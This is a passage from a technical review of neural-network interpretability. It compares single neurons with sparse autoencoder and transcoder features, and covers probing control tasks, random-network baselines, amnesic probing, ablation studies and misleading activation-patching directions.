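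Both results can be true because a readout can combine neurons to detect a concept that no single neuron represents. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 1 after "social", another has an activation of 1 at "security", and both are otherwise 0. Their sum is 2 for "social security" and 1 if only one of the words is present, so a threshold of 1.5 identifies the phrase perfectly. If the other texts are split evenly between the two words, each neuron alone responds to half of them and has an AUC of only 0.75. The layer contains the information, but the test doesn't show that the model ever combines the two neurons this way.

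The advantage of transcoder features on this task varies a lot. In Qwen 3 4B, a transcoder trained with a special method matched the pair in 21.7% of cases, while one trained with the ordinary method did so in only 2.6%, although their AUCs were similar. Having more units to choose from may also help. Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons than an ordinary model but uses only some of them for each token. Its neurons matched the pair in 20.1% of cases, about as often as the better Qwen transcoder.

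### How much do the benchmarks measure?

Ye and colleagues tested neurons from five language models on SAEBench, a set of tests designed for SAEs. Neurons and SAE features had similar scores on all eight measures, and human evaluators found features with a clear concept almost equally easily in both. Neurons did better on absorption, which measures how often a simple concept such as "starts with S" is split among several features. In the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, the neurons scored 0.000 and the SAE 0.087, where lower is better.

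But some of these tests barely distinguish a trained model from an untrained one. Ye and colleagues included a model with random weights as a baseline, and its sparse probing accuracy was not far below the others:

| Units in the middle layer | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.846 | 0.879 |
| Neurons | 0.827 | 0.876 |
| The ten most active neurons | 0.768 | 0.832 |
| Model with random weights | 0.798 | 0.837 |

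The random model's absorption scores were also close to zero (0.007 and 0.002). Similar scores for neurons and SAE features are therefore weak evidence that the two are equally interpretable. Keeping only the ten most active neurons lowered accuracy slightly below the random baseline. A strict threshold may make neurons easier to describe, but it can remove information that a readout would use.

### Descriptions and effects

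Knowing when a feature is active isn't enough to know what it does. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) therefore examine a feature's weights instead of the text that activates it. They multiply the feature's output direction by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens, to find which tokens the feature makes more likely.

In two Gemma-2 models, about a quarter of SAE features promoted a coherent group of tokens, such as "ice", "chilled" and "frozen". The exact share depends on cutoffs that Liu and Deng chose after inspecting examples. When they removed some of these features while the model was running, the score of the token that each feature promotes most changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model. Removing other features of comparable size changed the scores by 0.02 to 0.13. Features that don't promote a coherent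 group may still matter in less direct ways, such as by changing which earlier words the model attends to.

Templeton and colleagues had also tested how features affect the model's behavior. When they fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation, Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. The feature's direction can therefore influence the model in a way that fits its description. The experiment is weaker evidence of what the feature does in ordinary text, where its activation never reaches that level.

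Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced a model's MLP layers with either transcoders or a small number of active neurons, and measured how much the model's predictions changed using the KL divergence, which is 0 if the predicted probabilities stay the same. Neurons alone did badly. With a trained linear correction to their output, they preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but still reconstructed the layers' outputs less accurately. Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. That may be right, but the comparison favours neurons, because the correction was trained directly to lower the KL divergence and the published transcoders apparently had no such extra training.

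### Small groups of neurons

Shilov and colleagues searched for groups of neurons that a model uses together, without deciding in advance what the groups should do. For each of ten million pieces of text, they estimated which neurons in Llama 3.1 8B most influenced the next token. They then linked neurons that were influential on the same texts more often than expected by chance, and used an algorithm to divide this network of links into groups.

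To test a group, they used new texts and set neurons to zero in the layers that the group spans. A group had to pass three tests:

1. Removing the group changes the model's prediction substantially.
2. Removing nearly all other MLP neurons in those layers, and keeping the group, leaves the prediction almost unchanged.
3. Removing nearly all MLP neurons in those layers, including the group, changes the prediction substantially. Otherwise the second test would prove little, because the layers might not matter for this text.

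One group makes words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". It consists of six neurons in six layers. Removing them gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. Keeping them and removing nearly all of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers gave only 0.053. (In both this test and the general ones, a few neurons that are influential on a large share of all texts stayed active.)

Removing any one of the six had almost no effect, and the average divergence stayed between 0.06 and 0.07. Someone who silenced neurons one at a time, as Morcos and colleagues did in image classifiers, would conclude that none of these neurons matters, although together they are essential. Other groups depend more on single neurons. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

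These groups are combinations of neurons, but unlike the directions that a probe or an SAE finds, they need no learned weights, because each neuron is either left unchanged or set to zero. Individual neurons can therefore be useful units for explaining a computation even if no single neuron explains it.

It's unclear how much of a model's behaviour such groups can explain. For 10.3% of new texts, Shilov and colleagues found at least one group of up to 128 neurons that passed all three tests, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Even a group that passes explains only what certain layers contribute to the prediction. For 3.3% of texts, a single group explained the contribution of at least twelve layers.

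Many of the groups they found have narrow functions. In an automatic classification, 42% related to common phrases, such as "each other", and another 20% made particular tokens less likely. Grammar accounted for only 3% of the groups but 15% of the texts that the classified groups explained. The verb agreement that Arora and colleagues studied may therefore be an unusually favourable case for neurons.

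The method can also miss groups. It uses only the last token of each text, so it can't find a computation in which some neurons act on earlier words and others combine the results. It also assigns each neuron to just one group at a time, which is a poor fit for a polysemantic neuron that takes part in several. The 10.3% therefore measures what this search found in one model and isn't an upper limit on how much small groups of neurons could explain.

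## Does selectivity in a projection show that the network uses it?

A layer has far more possible weighted sums than neurons, so a search over weighted sums has many more chances to find something selective. The main objection to projection selectivity is that if the search creates the selectivity, the result overstates what the layer encodes. For example, the readout from eight neurons that recognises word pairs such as "social security" may combine those neurons in a way the model never does.

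The objection contains two claims. The first is that the selectivity comes from chance, the training of the probe or the input, rather than from what the network learned. Researchers can test this with held-out data and comparisons with random labels or random networks. The second is that the network encodes the distinction but doesn't use it. Testing this usually requires changing the activations and measuring the effect on the output.

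### Fitting random labels

We have seen that a weighted sum can fit random labels when units outnumber images. Thomas Cover, an information theorist, worked out in 1965 what happens with more images. Suppose the activations for P images are in general position, which for two units means that no three of them lie on a line. There are 2ᴾ ways to divide the images into two classes. A weighted sum of N units with a threshold can reproduce this many of them:

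2 × [C(P − 1, 0) + C(P − 1, 1) + … + C(P − 1, N)]

Here C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from a. With two units and four images, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. If the four images lie at the corners of a square, the two exceptions give one label to one pair of opposite corners and the other label to the other pair. The earlier example, with cats at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and dogs at (0, 1) and (1, 0), is one of these.

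For a layer of 2,048 units, the formula gives:

| Images | Share of random labellings that a weighted sum fits perfectly |
|---|---|
| 2,049 | 100% |
| 3,900 | 99.9% |
| 4,098 | 50% |
| 4,300 | 0.1% |

The change happens abruptly at about two images per unit. Below that point, perfect separation of the training images is no evidence that the layer encodes the classes. Above it, a probe can no longer fit random labels perfectly, but its accuracy on the training images is still better than chance.

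Testing on held-out data fully addresses this part of the objection, because a probe trained on independent random labels classifies only half of the new images correctly on average. Choosing the best of 2,048 neurons can also produce gains by chance, so neurons need the same check, although there are far fewer opportunities for such gains.

### Random labels that work on new data

Testing a probe on held-out data doesn't help if the probe can learn an arbitrary rule that also holds for the new examples. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang showed this with ELMo, a language model from 2018. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For comparison, they built a control task that gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which was the same in every sentence. ELMo couldn't have learned these tags, so a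 probe could predict them only by memorising which word has which tag. But most words in the new sentences had also occurred in the training sentences, so memorising worked on held-out data too.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
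| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference the probe's selectivity, which is unrelated to the selectivity of a unit. By this measure, linear probes are much better evidence than probes with a large hidden layer, which score 0.1 points higher on the real tags but over 20 points higher on the random ones. But even a linear probe correctly predicts 71.2% of the random tags, so high accuracy on new text doesn't prove that a layer represents parts of speech as such. The layer may represent only the identity of each word, and the probe may memorize each word's tag.

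They also probed a network with random, untrained layers on top of ELMo's word embeddings. A linear probe on it predicted 96.3% of the real tags, compared with 97.2% for ELMo's first layer and 96.6% for its second. The probe could therefore reach almost the same accuracy without anything those layers had learned about context. Training mattered more for the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, where accuracy was 79.9% with the untrained layers and 89.7% with ELMo's first layer.

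The control task also changes the comparison between the two trained layers. A probe on the second layer was slightly less accurate on real tags, but it predicted only 65.2% of the random ones, compared with 71.2% for the first layer and 75.7% for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the second layer rely less on the identity of the word. If so, the layers could differ more in what they encode than the small difference in accuracy on real tags suggests.

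Other researchers have criticised the design of the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but always has the same tag in the control task. The best probe for the control therefore just memorises each word's tag, and the task doesn't resemble natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which the control ranked probes wrongly. The paper's own probe predicted 74.48% of the random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes tested, although other experiments indicated the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can transmit the labels using the layer's activations, so that a probe gets a worse score if it needs a lot of effort to reach its accuracy.

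These criticisms make the exact size of the difference hard to interpret. The control still shows that a probe can memorise arbitrary labels for familiar words, which testing on new sentences doesn't reveal.

### Sparse autoencoders and random baselines

SAEs also search for directions, so they need similar comparisons. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge whether highlighted words in other texts activated the feature. In the larger models, the scores on this task were similar for trained and random networks.

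Heap and colleagues also tested a control in which the trained network received random noise in place of each word's embedding, with new noise every time the word appeared. Scores fell to nearly chance. The scoring method therefore doesn't give high scores to everything, and the high scores for random networks must depend on some regularity in the input. Random networks may score well because most words and topics are rare in text, and a random network preserves much of this sparse structure. They also consider whether random networks add such structure themselves, and don't decide between the two explanations.

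Trained and random networks did differ on another measure, the range of tokens that a feature responds to. This range widened in the later layers of trained networks, whereas features in random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. An SAE feature that responds only to the word "bridge" is therefore weak evidence that the network learned anything. A feature that responds to many different kinds of coding error, such as the one that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet, would be harder to explain without learning.

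Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did the reverse and kept the language model trained but made part of the SAE random. They tested three versions, mainly on Gemma-2-2B:

- **Frozen decoder.** Each feature's output direction is random and stays fixed.
- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that determine which inputs activate a feature are random and stay fixed, although its threshold can change.
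- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each output direction starts at random and can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

These baselines came close to ordinary SAEs on the usual tests. They scored 0.87 for interpretability (0.90 for ordinary SAEs), 0.69 for sparse probing (0.72), and 0.73 for changing specific facts in the model's output (0.72). Their reconstructions explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary SAEs.

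High scores on these tests therefore can't show that an SAE has learned the right directions. They don't show that its features are meaningless either, because training still adjusts the rest of each baseline. In the soft-frozen version, training can also turn each direction by up to 37 degrees, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.8. If the 73,728 starting directions are uniformly random in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the closest one to any given target is about 85 degrees away, and training can bring it to within about 48 degrees.

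Korznikov and colleagues have stronger evidence from artificial data, where they knew the correct features. They built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, as is typical in practice, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent, and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features that produced them.

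### Removing what a probe finds

All of these comparisons test whether a distinction is present, not whether the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, emphasises that researchers still have to be careful about this difference.

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether BERT, a language model from 2018, uses information about a property by removing that information. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations that feed BERT's word-prediction layer. They removed the directions the classifier relied on, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated this until a new classifier did little better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the remaining activations to the word-prediction layer and measured its accuracy.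 As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any removal, in a test where it could see the word it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of guessing the most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
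| End of phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can find but the network doesn't seem to need. A probe recognised them well, but removing information about them did no harm. Removing information about parts of speech, however, did far more damage than removing random directions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, although six is too few for a reliable estimate.

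The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because the method removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Removing 738 random directions was almost as harmful, so most of the damage may be unrelated to grammar. Removing a property also removes anything correlated with it. To test for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the word-prediction layer the correct labels for the removed property and retrained it. Its accuracy returned to nearly its original level or higher for the other five properties, but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations.

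The evidence about phrase boundaries also depends on the test. BERT's accuracy was 57.7% at predicting hidden words, which was most of its training. Removing information about phrase starts lowered this to 56.9%, compared with 57.5% for removing random directions. For phrase ends, the figures were 56.2% and 57.3%. So the network may make some use of phrase boundaries after all. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that an earlier layer may already have used this information, and removing it from the final activations wouldn't reveal that.

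### Silencing single neurons

A neuron can also be selective without the network depending on it. When Morcos and colleagues silenced units one at a time, the rank correlation between a unit's SI and the resulting damage was only 0.095 in a small network for handwritten digits. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR10, it was −0.428, so silencing the more selective feature maps tended to do less damage.

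The average drop in accuracy over all classes is a poor test of whether a network uses a unit that matters for only a few of them. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, silenced single units in an AlexNet that recognises 365 kinds of place. Silencing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A drop of 23 points in one of 365 classes changes the overall average by only 0.06 points.

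Zhou and colleagues silenced individual units in the last convolutional layer, and for more than half of them, accuracy on some class fell by over 10 points. Silencing more selective units reduced accuracy more on the most affected class, but less overall. When they rotated the layer's axes at random and silenced the new axes instead, individual classes lost less accuracy. Choosing the most affected of 365 classes would exaggerate the damage from any change, but this comparison allows for that.

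Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, offer another explanation for the weak correlation. They trained small fully connected networks and deleted neurons cumulatively, starting with either the most or the least informative about the class. When they ranked the neurons of all layers together, their results agreed with those of Morcos and colleagues. When they ranked each layer separately, deleting the more informative neurons generally did more damage, at least in networks with ReLU.

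This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses across the combined groups. Suppose two early neurons carry 0.1 and 0.2 bits about the class and cause losses of 5 and 6 points when deleted, while two late neurons carry 0.6 and 0.7 bits and cause losses of 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, deleting the more informative neuron causes the larger loss, but across all four neurons, more information tends to go with smaller losses. This would happen if the early neurons detect general features that the rest of the network depends on and the late neurons duplicate one another.

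Amjad and colleagues found signs of such duplication. In one layer of 500 neurons, they had to delete about 250 of the most informative neurons before the network stopped working, although 100 of those were enough for full accuracy. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also reports that several units can represent the same feature.

It's unclear how much of the original result the paradox explains. The within-layer pattern was less clear in networks with batch normalization, which Morcos and colleagues used in their convolutional networks.

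If an ablation does a lot of damage, the network depends on something in the part removed, but not necessarily on the selectivity measured there. An ablation that does no damage shows even less, because other neurons may carry the same information or take over when one is missing. The result also depends on the value that replaces a unit's activation. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a unit at its average activation did more harm than setting it to zero, while Amjad and colleagues found that it sometimes did slightly less.

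Ablation also can't show whether a network had to learn selective neurons. The experiments with a selectivity penalty could, and *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes from them that class selectivity in single neurons may be a red herring. But networks may need other kinds of selectivity. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Ukita (2018) found that silencing units that strongly prefer edges at a particular angle did more damage than silencing units with a weaker preference.

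### Directions that work only when activated artificially

Activation patching is a more specific intervention than ablation. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces some of its activations with those from another input, and checks whether the output changes to match the other input. Patching a single direction replaces only the activation along that direction. Even if this changes the output as expected, the network may not normally use the direction.

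Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that this can be wrong. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The first unit follows the input perfectly but is disconnected, because its value doesn't affect the output. The second could change the output but is dormant, because it is always zero, so only the third unit carries the signal from input to output.

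Suppose the input is 1 and we patch in the activation that an input of 3 produces along the direction (1, 1, 0). The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. The patch has exactly the expected effect, although neither of the first two units affects the output in normal use. The difference between the two inputs comes from the disconnected first unit, and the patch adds half of that difference to the dormant second unit, which has a weight of 2 in the output.

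Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. If a sentence names Mary and John and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "Mary", partly by tracking the positions of the names. They used gradient descent to find a direction among the neurons of one MLP layer that would make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. They then measured how much of the model's normal preference for the correct name each patch removed.

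| What the patch replaced | Preference removed |
|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% |
| The part of it that can affect the output | 13.5% |
| The disconnected part | 0% |
| All of the layer's neurons | −8% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

Patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the correct answer, even though the MLP direction looks important. Removing the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output also eliminates most of the direction's effect, as expected if the rest is mostly dormant. Such directions are probably easy to find, because the layer's 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 outputs. At least 2,304 dimensions, or three quarters of the space, therefore have no effect on anything later in the model.

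Changing a single neuron is safer in one respect, because the change affects the output through the neuron's usual weights. But other neurons may usually cancel that effect, so patching one neuron can also mislead.

Makelov and colleagues used the same kind of search to find the direction in the residual stream, at a point between the parts of the model that write the position signal and those that read it. Unlike the MLP direction, it keeps most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, which is good evidence that the model uses it. Testing the patches on new sentences probably wouldn't have distinguished the two directions, since a patch would activate the dormant pathway in those sentences too.
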